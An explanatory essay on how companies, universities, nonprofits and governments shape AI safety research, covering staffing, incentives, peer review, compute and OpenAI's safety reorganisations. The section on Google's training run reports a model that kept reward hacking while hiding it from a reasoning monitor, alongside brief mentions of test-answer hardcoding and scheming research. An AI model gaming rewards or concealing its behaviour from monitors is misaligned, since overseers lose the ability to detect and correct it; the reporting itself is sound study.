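# Choosing where to do AI safety research: how companies, universities, nonprofits and governments shape the work

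## Who does AI safety research, and what do their employers reward?

AI safety research is meant to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. The harms range from current failures, such as a chatbot giving instructions for a weapon, to the loss of human control over systems much more capable than today's. Universities, nonprofits, governments and the companies that build AI models fund most of the work. Each kind of employer rewards different results, so a research question that makes sense at one may make little sense at another.

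Who counts as an AI safety researcher depends on where one draws the line between AI safety and the closely related field of AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and already visible harms, while safety papers focused mostly on anticipating risks from AI capabilities. The study used a language model to score the papers and found that about 95% did not engage with the tensions between the fields. Much of the work in both fields aims to reduce harm from AI, but most headcounts of "AI safety" use the term in its narrower, anticipatory sense.

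### The four kinds of employer

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three have safety teams, but their teams working on capability and products are much larger. Among universities, the University of California, Berkeley has the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and MIT has its Algorithmic Alignment Group. The nonprofits include METR, an outside evaluator that measures what frontier models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control an AI system even if its goals are bad. Governments were the last to enter the field. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of its science and technology department, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI now has a longer name that includes "Super Intelligence", according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials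 to move to White House* (2026).

AI safety research began outside industry and government. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, in 2000, and for years only a few academics, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on the same concerns. Most others thought the subject "very fringe", as one professor put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded CHAI in 2016. By then DeepMind offered safety researchers more money and computing power than a university could, along with a fair amount of freedom, and OpenAI soon did the same. That freedom shrank around 2022, when both companies began selling products in earnest and tightened their control over what staff published. Some researchers who wanted to avoid both a company's constraints and a university's pace went to new nonprofits,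 including Redwood, founded in 2021, and METR, founded in 2023. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the institute that became AISI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Australia, Canada, Japan and several other countries have since set up similar bodies.

It is hard to say how many people do this work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed count, searched for organisations, visited their websites and estimated the full-time staff at each. It found about 600 people in technical research, twice the figure for 2022, and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. For companies, a newer count is much higher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, suggested that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic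 flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. In Britain, the AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff.

| Employer | Technical safety staff, September 2025 (sorted from the *Growth Analysis* list) | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | about 90 | about 373 in safety roles at four companies, March 2026 (Olson, via Mentat) |
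| Universities | about 130 | CHAI alone: about 18, against 10 on the list |
| Nonprofits, including training programmes | about 280 | none newer |
| Governments | about 50, nearly all at AISI | more than 100 at AISI (the institute's own figure) |

About 70 more people on the list work at smaller commercial firms, such as Goodfire, a start-up that does interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The nonprofit figure is slightly too high because the list includes Apart Research twice.

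The two company figures differ fourfold, and hiring over six months cannot explain much of the gap. The *Growth Analysis* counts 15 people at OpenAI, while Mentat reports about 200. The *Growth Analysis* included only teams that work full-time on technical safety, whereas Olson's tally, at least as Mentat summarises it, doesn't define "safety role" and may include policy staff and people who police product misuse. The university figure is probably too low. A CHAI researcher who supplied the corrected number for the centre also pointed out that many academics do safety research without calling it that, and that the list omits a number of Chinese institutes. The table shows that none of the four sectors is negligible, but its figures are too unreliable to rank them.

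### Who decides on hiring, promotion and renewal

At a university, professors choose new professors. A committee later decides whether to give them tenure, looking mostly at their papers, citations and grants, with the help of letters from outside experts. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers depend more on one supervisor and on how long that supervisor's grants last.

In a company, managers decide whom to hire, within a headcount set by their superiors. MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found two tracks at frontier companies. Research staff try out new ideas, while implementation staff put ideas into the models that customers use, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies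 fill the implementation jobs largely with their own engineers. Usefulness to the company's models presumably counts on both tracks, and it is nearly the whole job on the implementation track.

A nonprofit's director hires researchers, but a funder decides whether there is money to keep them the next year. The largest funder is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which according to Transformer has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) So a nonprofit researcher has two audiences: the director, who sees the work every week, and a grantmaker, who sees a proposal and some results.

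Ministers set the budget and remit within which officials choose researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives £66 million a year. Nobody below its senior leaders earns more than £145,000, and The New York Times reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. In 2025 the institute took on what it calls "a clearer, more focused remit" and changed the word "Safety" in its name to "Security". Political control is more direct in Washington. In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help run CAISI. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, Reuters reported, citing The Information. A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as a "tiny" body with no permanent leader. For a government researcher, renewal can therefore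 depend on whether the work, however good, still matches what the people in office want to know.

### How an employer affects the choice of problem

Employers influence which problems researchers study through the people they hire, the resources they provide, the work they permit and the results they reward, so they rarely need to assign a problem directly. All four influences can be seen in research on whether companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, make their users dependent on them. This is deployment-stage research, the study of what AI systems do once people use them. To answer the question convincingly, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

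**Hiring.** An organisation may never ask whether people become dependent on chatbots if nobody on its staff knows how to measure attachment or habit. The organisations that MATS interviewed mostly wanted people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, whom MATS calls "Iterators". They gave more weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate than to credentials, interviews or publications, because senior staff have little time to supervise and a bad hire takes up a lot of it. MATS has some interest in this finding because its fellowship produces such recommendations, but the reasoning is plausible. A psychologist who has spent ten years studying compulsive phone use would have the right skills to study chatbot dependence, but quite possibly no such colleague to recommend them. A psychology department would not need that recommendation to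 hire them. If the department then publishes more on dependence than a safety nonprofit does, that may be a selection effect, meaning the difference comes from who joined and not from the employer's influence on them.

Researchers need computing power, data, time and access to models. Access can mean sending a model questions, reading its internal workings or training it. An academic can question a commercial model like any other customer, and can study the internal workings of a model whose developer has released it for download. AISI tests leading models before release. Company staff can have the most access, although some told Transformer that they have little more than academics do. Employers differ just as much in computing power. Training a frontier model in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department has.

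The chatbot question, though, takes little computing power to study, but it does require a record of who talks to the chatbot, how often and for how long. The company that runs the chatbot has that record, and could also give a random half of its users a less affectionate version and compare the two groups. A professor would have to recruit volunteers and ask them to hand over their conversations, or build a chatbot on a downloadable model and run a trial with it. A nonprofit could do much the same, or have a program play a lonely user and see how various chatbots respond, which is quick but doesn't show how people are affected. AISI has the money and staff for a large trial but no regulatory power, so it could ask a company for usage records but not demand them.

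The time researchers have also affects which questions they study. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Dependence on a model, if it happens, takes months to develop. A doctoral student can wait for it, but the company will probably have replaced the model by the time the thesis is finished. An organisation that times its work to model releases will tend to pick questions it can answer before the next release.

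Publication review is an employer's check of a paper or post before it can be made public. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that the company's process involved an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The same person said that the prospect of review affected which projects people were willing to start. Expecting objections can be enough to deter a researcher, even if reviewers would have approved the paper. The employee's comments are one anonymous account of one company, so they don't show how often researchers avoid projects for this reason.

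Such caution would probably apply to a study of dependence. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Company lawyers could reasonably worry that an internal finding of dependence would be used as evidence. They could also reasonably want the company to find and fix the problem before a court does, so the lawsuit might make internal research on the question more likely but publication less likely. University researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval for research on human subjects. The committee may ask hard questions about lonely or very young participants, but it rules on how the study is run, not on its conclusions. In government, the limits vary by country and by year. AISI publishes research but shares much of it only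 with certain agencies and companies, while CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

**Rewards.** Academic careers depend heavily on peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Safety research doesn't fit this system well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that it has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of the newest work appears as blog posts or as preprints, which are papers put online before review. That suits researchers at a nonprofit, where a preprint that the right people read within a week can help a career more than an acceptance three months later. The chatbot question is easy for an academic to take on, because psychology and human-computer interaction journals would publish the paper.

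A company would reward the same study most if it produced something the product team could use, such as a test that detects signs of dependence before a new version is released. Any remedy would have to meet the constraint MATS describes, that it must not make the model worse in other ways, and a chatbot that people use less may also bring in less money. A nonprofit would need a funder who cared about the problem. Many donors to the field give because they fear catastrophe from far more powerful AI, and dependence on a chatbot can look to them like somebody else's problem. At AISI the closest heading is "Human Influence", which covers how AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy. A study of dependence would fit there if it treated dependence as lost autonomy, but it would fit less well as a study of loneliness. A researcher who chose the first framing to suit the institute would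 end up measuring different things.

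## What do universities reward, and which safety problems suit them?

Universities reward papers, citations and grants, and each matters most at a different stage of a career. A researcher can get from a doctorate to a permanent post by working on a safety problem that yields all three on schedule. Until researchers have a permanent post, it is very hard for them to work on a problem that might take six years and then fail.

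### From doctorate to tenure

A doctorate in computer science usually takes four to six years. Machine learning students are judged at the end mainly on their papers at large conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which serve the role that journals do in most other sciences. University hiring committees and company recruiters both read the list of papers closely. Some graduates become assistant professors after a year or two as postdoctoral researchers, and then have about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. By then their early papers have had time to collect citations, which the tenure committee can count.

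The committee also wants to see grants. Drawing on their experience as professors in the United States, Allen and Taufer (2026) write in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that universities often treat winning a grant as a sign of excellent research. Grants have become harder to win. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of American computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. If each proposal had an independent chance at those rates, a professor who submitted five would have had a 22% chance of winning nothing before the fall and a 35% chance after it.

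Allen and Taufer worry that faculty in this position will pursue what they can get funded over what they consider most important. They are writing about computing research in general, and they raise this as something for their profession to investigate. The problem may be worse for safety research. Transformer reports that federal agencies have limited interest in research on alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values, and that this is partly why the field relies on private donors.

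Supervisors can also narrow a doctoral student's choice of problem. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mainly about research with human subjects. One doctoral student described an adviser who only wanted better benchmark scores and, eventually, human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the thesis looking like an ordinary AI thesis. Another interviewee's mentors opposed working with human subjects at all.

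### Problems that fit in one paper

A conference paper runs to about ten pages, and reviewers judge it on its own. So it helps if a problem can be solved in months, its answer fits in those pages, and a number can show that the answer is better than the last one. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The median project took 123 days and four people. In the wider set of published papers they examined, researchers most often used Llama, a family of models that anyone can download. A downloaded model doesn't change halfway through an experiment, and researchers can retrain it or look inside it.

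Breaking a chatbot's refusals meets all of these conditions. A student downloads a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, finds an easy way around the training, and measures how often it works on a standard list of requests. A second paper can propose a defence and measure how far the success rate drops. It is harder to meet these conditions when studying whether a model that behaves well under supervision would still do so if it were far more capable and could act unobserved. Researchers can test pieces of this on today's models, but there is no agreed measure for the whole question, and a year of careful work might not produce a paper.

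Research on people falls between the two. A journal would publish the study of chatbot dependence described earlier, but the study would be slow and expensive. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had planned a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI but dropped it after losing a grant. A colleague of one interviewee ran large studies of people and wanted to go back to benchmarks because they could be finished in a few months.

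One survey result seems to count against the idea that careers steer the choice of problem. Respondents rated how much various obstacles had limited their research with human participants, on a scale from 0 to 4. They rated lack of time 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, but career effects and publication effects only about 1 each. Perhaps they feel little career pressure, or perhaps they experience it as a lack of time, because a month spent recruiting volunteers delays their next submission. The question covered only this kind of research, so the ratings can't settle how much careers influence which problems researchers choose.

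### How much of acceptance is luck

Because so much depends on acceptance, it matters how reliably conferences choose papers. NeurIPS has tested this twice by having two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's chairs and reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

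| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same, if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because many papers could reasonably go either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that the committees had marked as borderline, the share of inconsistent verdicts in 2021 fell to 16%. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with three in common.

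Cortes and Lawrence also counted how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Review scores had no detectable relation to citations among the accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among the rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, and advised universities to give less weight to "top-tier" publications when judging individuals.

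This noise gives students a reason to write more papers. If a committee would accept a large paper half the time, its author has an even chance of getting nothing in any one round. If the author could split it into four papers with the same odds each, that chance would drop to one in sixteen. This assumes that the smaller papers are as good as the large one and that the decisions are independent, and authors can resubmit a rejected paper a few months later. Still, the temptation is strong enough that Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, announced measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme.

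Meanwhile, conference submissions have risen sharply. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, give NeurIPS submissions as 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, and expect more than 60,000 at ICLR 2027. They estimate that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took researchers 184,000 hours, assuming two hours a review. The ICLR (2026) organisers counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, about four each. When authors asked for lighter reviewing duties in May, ACL Rolling Review's editors refused because they could find nobody to take over the work (*An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, 2026). The ICML chairs think that generative AI has added to the growth, which is plausible, but as *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out, submission counts alone can't show that automation caused it.

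Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two NeurIPS experiments, but the disagreement hardly changed, which suggests that crowding had not made decisions more random. Submissions have more than tripled again since 2021, and no one has run a third experiment.

The new limits on submissions could matter more to safety researchers than the noise does. For 2027, ICLR allows authors only one paper each if neither they nor their co-authors have published at a major machine learning venue. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the rule blocked fewer than 4% of papers, but the newest authors led about three-quarters of those. Safety research attracts people from other fields and people who have only posted their work online. A psychologist working with someone who has only posted online could submit just one paper that year, unless a researcher who had published at a major venue joined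 them.

The experiments and the submission counts cover all of machine learning. Safety papers go through the same review process, so the noise presumably affects them too, but neither experiment measured whether reviewers treat them better or worse than other papers.

### Slow recognition for unusual work

Citations raise a different problem of timing. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) studied 1,056,936 articles from 2001, across all the sciences. They called a paper novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. By this measure, 11% of the papers were novel. They called a paper "highly novel" if it ranked in the top 1% of its field for novelty.

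The highly novel papers were riskier than ordinary ones, and their advantage often took years to appear. Over 14 years their citation counts varied 15% more, and their odds of being among the most-cited 1% of their field were 40% higher. If a comparable ordinary paper had a 1% probability of reaching that group, a highly novel one had about 1.4%. Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited for the first three years, and more likely from the fourth. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show an advantage. Novel work also appeared in journals with lower average citation rates, and much of its recognition came from outside its own field.

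A paper published in the third year of a six-year tenure clock has had three years to collect citations when the committee meets. Highly novel work does worst in those first three years, so an assistant professor who wanted credit for an unusual idea would have to publish it almost as soon as the clock started.

How well this applies to AI safety is uncertain. The articles are 25 years old, and machine learning researchers now read and cite one another's work within weeks. A measure based on journals is also a poor fit for a field that cites mostly conference papers and preprints. The study gives a reason to expect interdisciplinary safety work to earn credit slowly, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be.

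### Four chips at a time

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed survey of academics' computing resources, covered only 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four graphics processors, the chips on which AI models run, for days at a time. 85% had no budget for renting more from a cloud provider, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their university's machines at three out of five or lower. Respondents were recruited by word of mouth and social media, so the percentages are rough, but sampling error can't explain the gap between four chips and the 100,000 or more behind a frontier model.

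They then worked out that such machines, with four good data-centre chips and careful tuning, can train a language model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) from scratch in 18 days. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, still small by commercial standards, would take 170 days. So an academic can watch how a small model develops a behaviour during training, or study the inner workings of a larger model that somebody else has trained. Interpretability suits these limits well, and 57% of the respondents already used their chips to analyse models. But academics can't use these resources to find out how a dangerous tendency first arises during a frontier model's training.

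The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University earlier surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, and more of them named talent than computing as a limit on which projects they pursued. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. In an interview with AIhub, the researchers who ran the survey suggested that this was because academics without much computing power had already moved into subfields that need less of it. If that's right, computing may have decided what these academics work on years before the survey, and the survey answers are poor evidence that it doesn't matter.

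More chips seem to help academics only a little on the problems they choose to study. Hao and colleagues found a modest link between the number of processors and citations, and accepted and rejected papers at ICLR had used very similar amounts of compute. The United States is building a shared national computing resource for AI research, whose pilot has supported about 900 research teams and educators. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run it, though one frontier training run costs several times that.

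### What tenure, teaching and academic freedom protect

Academic freedom is the convention that scholars choose their own questions and publish their answers without the university's approval. Tenure protects this freedom because a university can normally dismiss a tenured professor only for serious misconduct or in a financial emergency. A tenured professor can therefore publish a result that embarrasses an AI company, or work for ten years on a theory of machine goals that may fail, without losing their job.

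Teaching takes a lot of time, which Allen and Taufer count as a scarce resource alongside money. But because universities pay professors partly to teach, a professor whose grant proposals all fail still has a salary, while a nonprofit researcher in the same position may not have one. Teaching also introduces professors to new students, many of whom now want to work on safety. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that "academia is not hurting for students".

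Tenure does not protect students and postdoctoral researchers, who do much of a laboratory's work and still need papers within a few years. Even a professor who no longer cares about publications therefore has to find them problems that produce some. Tenure also doesn't pay for chips, and it often comes more than ten years after the start of a doctorate, which is little comfort to somebody who expects AI to transform the world well before then. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, told Transformer that people with such short forecasts may feel they "can't be standing around writing" papers.

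### Do academics avoid the problems that matter most?

Some safety researchers outside universities conclude from this that academics spend their time on small subproblems, such as gaining a few points on a benchmark, and avoid the uncertain long-term questions on which safety may depend. A doctoral student interviewed by Bo and colleagues noticed "some prejudice" of this kind among safety researchers, who felt that much of the good work had come from outside universities.

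The history doesn't support the strong version of the charge. Nick Bostrom popularised one of the field's best-known thought experiments in a 2003 philosophy paper, while he was at Oxford. In it, a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The paper reported no experiment and improved no benchmark. Philosophy departments don't expect either, so incentives vary within academia.

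Work at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley shows that a long-term worry can also fit into a technical paper. In 2016 Russell and several colleagues analysed a simple game about whether a robot would let its user switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the user. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the user knows which case is true and switches it off in the bad one, the average is 5. A robot that is unsure what its user wants therefore has a reason to let the user switch it off. The argument fails if the user judges badly or the robot becomes too sure of what the user wants, and later papers could take up each of those cases. The format forced Russell and his colleagues to state the problem precisely.

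But these examples are weak evidence against a more modest charge. Russell had been a professor for decades and had co-written the standard textbook on AI before founding the centre, so his example shows what someone with tenure can do but is little guide to what a third-year doctoral student can. Two famous successes also don't show how often universities produce important safety ideas, and nobody has a reliable count for each sector. People who try to make one disagree about what to include. Universities produce a huge amount of research on neighbouring topics, such as making models robust to unusual inputs. If that work carries over to much more capable systems, academia's contribution is large even though few of the researchers had safety in mind, but if safety needs people who aim at it directly, most of that work counts for little.

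The critics' alternative also has problems. Outside the conferences, a safety researcher's reputation depends on preprints, social media and forum posts. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that there is less reason to publish at a conference when influence depends on "how many Twitter likes you get". Many alignment researchers post first on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. A more selective sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, admits members once existing members trust their work. Comments there are fast and often expert, but the commenters tend to share the author's assumptions.

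There are signs that this causes problems. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore its conferences and then rediscover its methods. A group of critics has compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims, to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, whose authors read too much into their animals' behavior. The critics note that much of the scheming research comes from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believe that very powerful AI is near. David Krueger, who chose a university career, once asked researchers outside academia why they didn't submit to machine learning conferences. One answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

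In the NeurIPS experiments, conference reviewers, who are usually strangers to the author, were poor at picking out the best papers but did notice the weak ones. Researchers who skip review avoid its unreliable judgments of good papers, but they also lose a check that seems to catch bad ones. That check may be getting worse, since some overworked reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews, a practice that ICML has condemned. Young researchers face conflicting incentives, because conferences reward results that a tired stranger can verify quickly, while forums reward results that already interested readers find important.

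### Whose evidence people believe

University researchers have no product to defend, which is an advantage that doesn't depend on speed or chips. A policy manager at a nonprofit told Bo and colleagues that companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and that people trust the results anyway because they assume the companies employ the best scientists. The manager's organisation funds student fellowships at universities, partly because universities have ethics committees and partly because it considers them more neutral. A governance researcher at a university suggested that companies wanting rigorous studies should behave more like academics. Bo and colleagues themselves stress that companies benefit greatly from skilled researchers and large stores of data on real use.

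Of the 17 people interviewed, 14 worked at universities and only one at a company. The interviewers were all academics too, and they found most of their participants through a single conference on safe and ethical AI. The interviews show that some people in the field distrust company evidence, and why, but not that university studies are more accurate. An academic who needs a striking result to get tenure also has an interest in the outcome, though a different one from a company's.

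Chesterman and Loy (2026) would have universities build on this advantage. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that universities can't compete with companies in developing the most advanced AI and should concentrate on judging research, checking whether its results can be repeated, and acting as a counterweight to private interests. Both hold senior posts at the National University of Singapore, so they have a stake in universities remaining important. The main obstacle, which they acknowledge, is that the leading models are increasingly closed to outsiders. A professor is free to publish evidence that a company's safety claim is false, but can only get that evidence if the company has released enough of the model or the data to repeat the test.

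## Which safety problems do AI companies give their researchers the means to study?

AI companies give their researchers the most help with problems that are relevant to the next model: training it to behave well, testing it before release and noticing when it misbehaves in use. Companies can supply resources for this work that few others have. A project that may take five years and improve no product gets lower priority for the same chips and engineers, and often loses them.

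### What a company can supply

A developer can save copies of a model throughout training. Its researchers can then compare the model before and after it develops an unwanted behavior, read what it wrote while attempting each training task, and check which scores reinforced the behavior. Outside researchers normally get only the finished model. AISI gets some models shortly before release, but most of the training is over by then.

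Companies rarely disclose how much computing power their safety teams receive. But even 1% of the 100,000 chips used for a frontier model would be 1,000 chips, 250 times as many as a typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use.

A company also knows how people use its models. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how people interact with Claude, the company's chatbot, and interviews them about it. For a study published in March 2026, nearly 81,000 users described what they hoped for and feared from AI. Anthropic could invite them through the product, although users who accepted may differ from those who didn't. The company has released a dataset for independent researchers, but they can study only the records it chose to include.

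Some safety research also needs the company's engineers. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity has to run alongside the model on the company's servers, fast enough not to delay customers. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic already runs such monitors, although its researchers don't yet trust them as a main line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team also helps investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems. Investigators often need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, which they can't check without access to its internal workings.

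### Google's accidental penalty

A finding from October 2026 shows what inside access makes possible. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Sometimes the model scores well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked for a program that passes certain tests may write the expected answers into the code. Researchers often catch reward hacking by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, because many models write there that they are about to take a shortcut.

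Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by cheating less, or by cheating just as much and leaving it out of the reasoning.

Google's full safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon*, gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of its hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

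If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number missing from the model's reasoning would have grown from about 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned there fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded a small drop in hacking, even though the total rose.

In a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence about whether the penalty affected the hacking itself, because models often find more shortcuts as training goes on, with or without a penalty. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

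The run was small and did not belong to any production model, so a well-equipped university group could probably have afforded something like it. An outsider could also produce the effect on purpose in a downloadable model. But only Google had the records to discover that the mistake had happened in its own training and to measure what followed. The company also had an obvious reason to let its staff look. It relies on written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, so it needs to know what makes that reasoning less informative. (Whether a company will let its researchers publish such a result is a separate matter.)

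### Competition for computing power

Chips that run a safety experiment can't serve customers or train the next model at the same time. A product team can say roughly how it would use the chips and how much money that would earn, but a team studying how to control AI systems that don't exist yet can't. The safety team therefore depends on senior managers to protect its share of the chips.

OpenAI once publicly promised such protection. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find out within four years how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. This was a large amount, but it was fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2% of the new total.

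The team did get to train models that outsiders couldn't, including GPT-4. In its best-known experiment, published that December, researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising machines that outperform them. GPT-4 performed better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have with correct answers to learn from.

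Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had existed for about ten months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", The Verge reported. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, citing unnamed sources, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

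Other safety researchers left during the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and that only about 16 remained by August. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than an organised protest. His figures are one former employee's estimate. They also cover a narrower group than Mentat's figure of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI in 2026, so comparing them doesn't show whether safety work there has grown or shrunk.

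AI companies also turn down requests from researchers who work on capabilities. A press report, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, describes how Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher, wanted to build models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and computing power, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist. If their account is right, the company was favouring work that would improve ChatGPT soon over work that might help later, and long-term safety research suffered along with other long-term research.

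Being close to the product doesn't guarantee success either. The same report says that Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy at OpenAI, left for Anthropic after she was given the job of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Two people familiar with her exit called that mission "impossible." Vallone did not comment. OpenAI had the usage records to study the problem, but a researcher would also need to know how to make a popular chatbot less absorbing and have the authority to do it.

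### OpenAI's 2026 merger of safety and research

A team gives researchers staff, a budget and agreement about what is worth doing. When a company breaks one up, its unfinished projects need a new sponsor. OpenAI has done this several times. In February 2026 it dissolved its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as an apparent successor to the earlier Superalignment team. The Mission Alignment team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July.

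The largest change came in the same month. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation that placed OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

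Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that the demands on safety were rising because the company was "training models at a much faster cadence" and the time between releases had fallen sharply. On that schedule, a safety team that first sees a model after training may have too little time to change anything. A team inside the research organisation can influence the training data and the scoring before the model learns unwanted behaviour. It may also get access to models more easily, since the people who control them and the people who want to test them now have the same boss.

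But that boss also has to deliver new models, so the same person is responsible for both a safety project and the training run it would take chips from. Faster releases also give researchers more reason to study questions they can answer quickly, such as whether a new model helps with cyberattacks or cheats on coding tasks.

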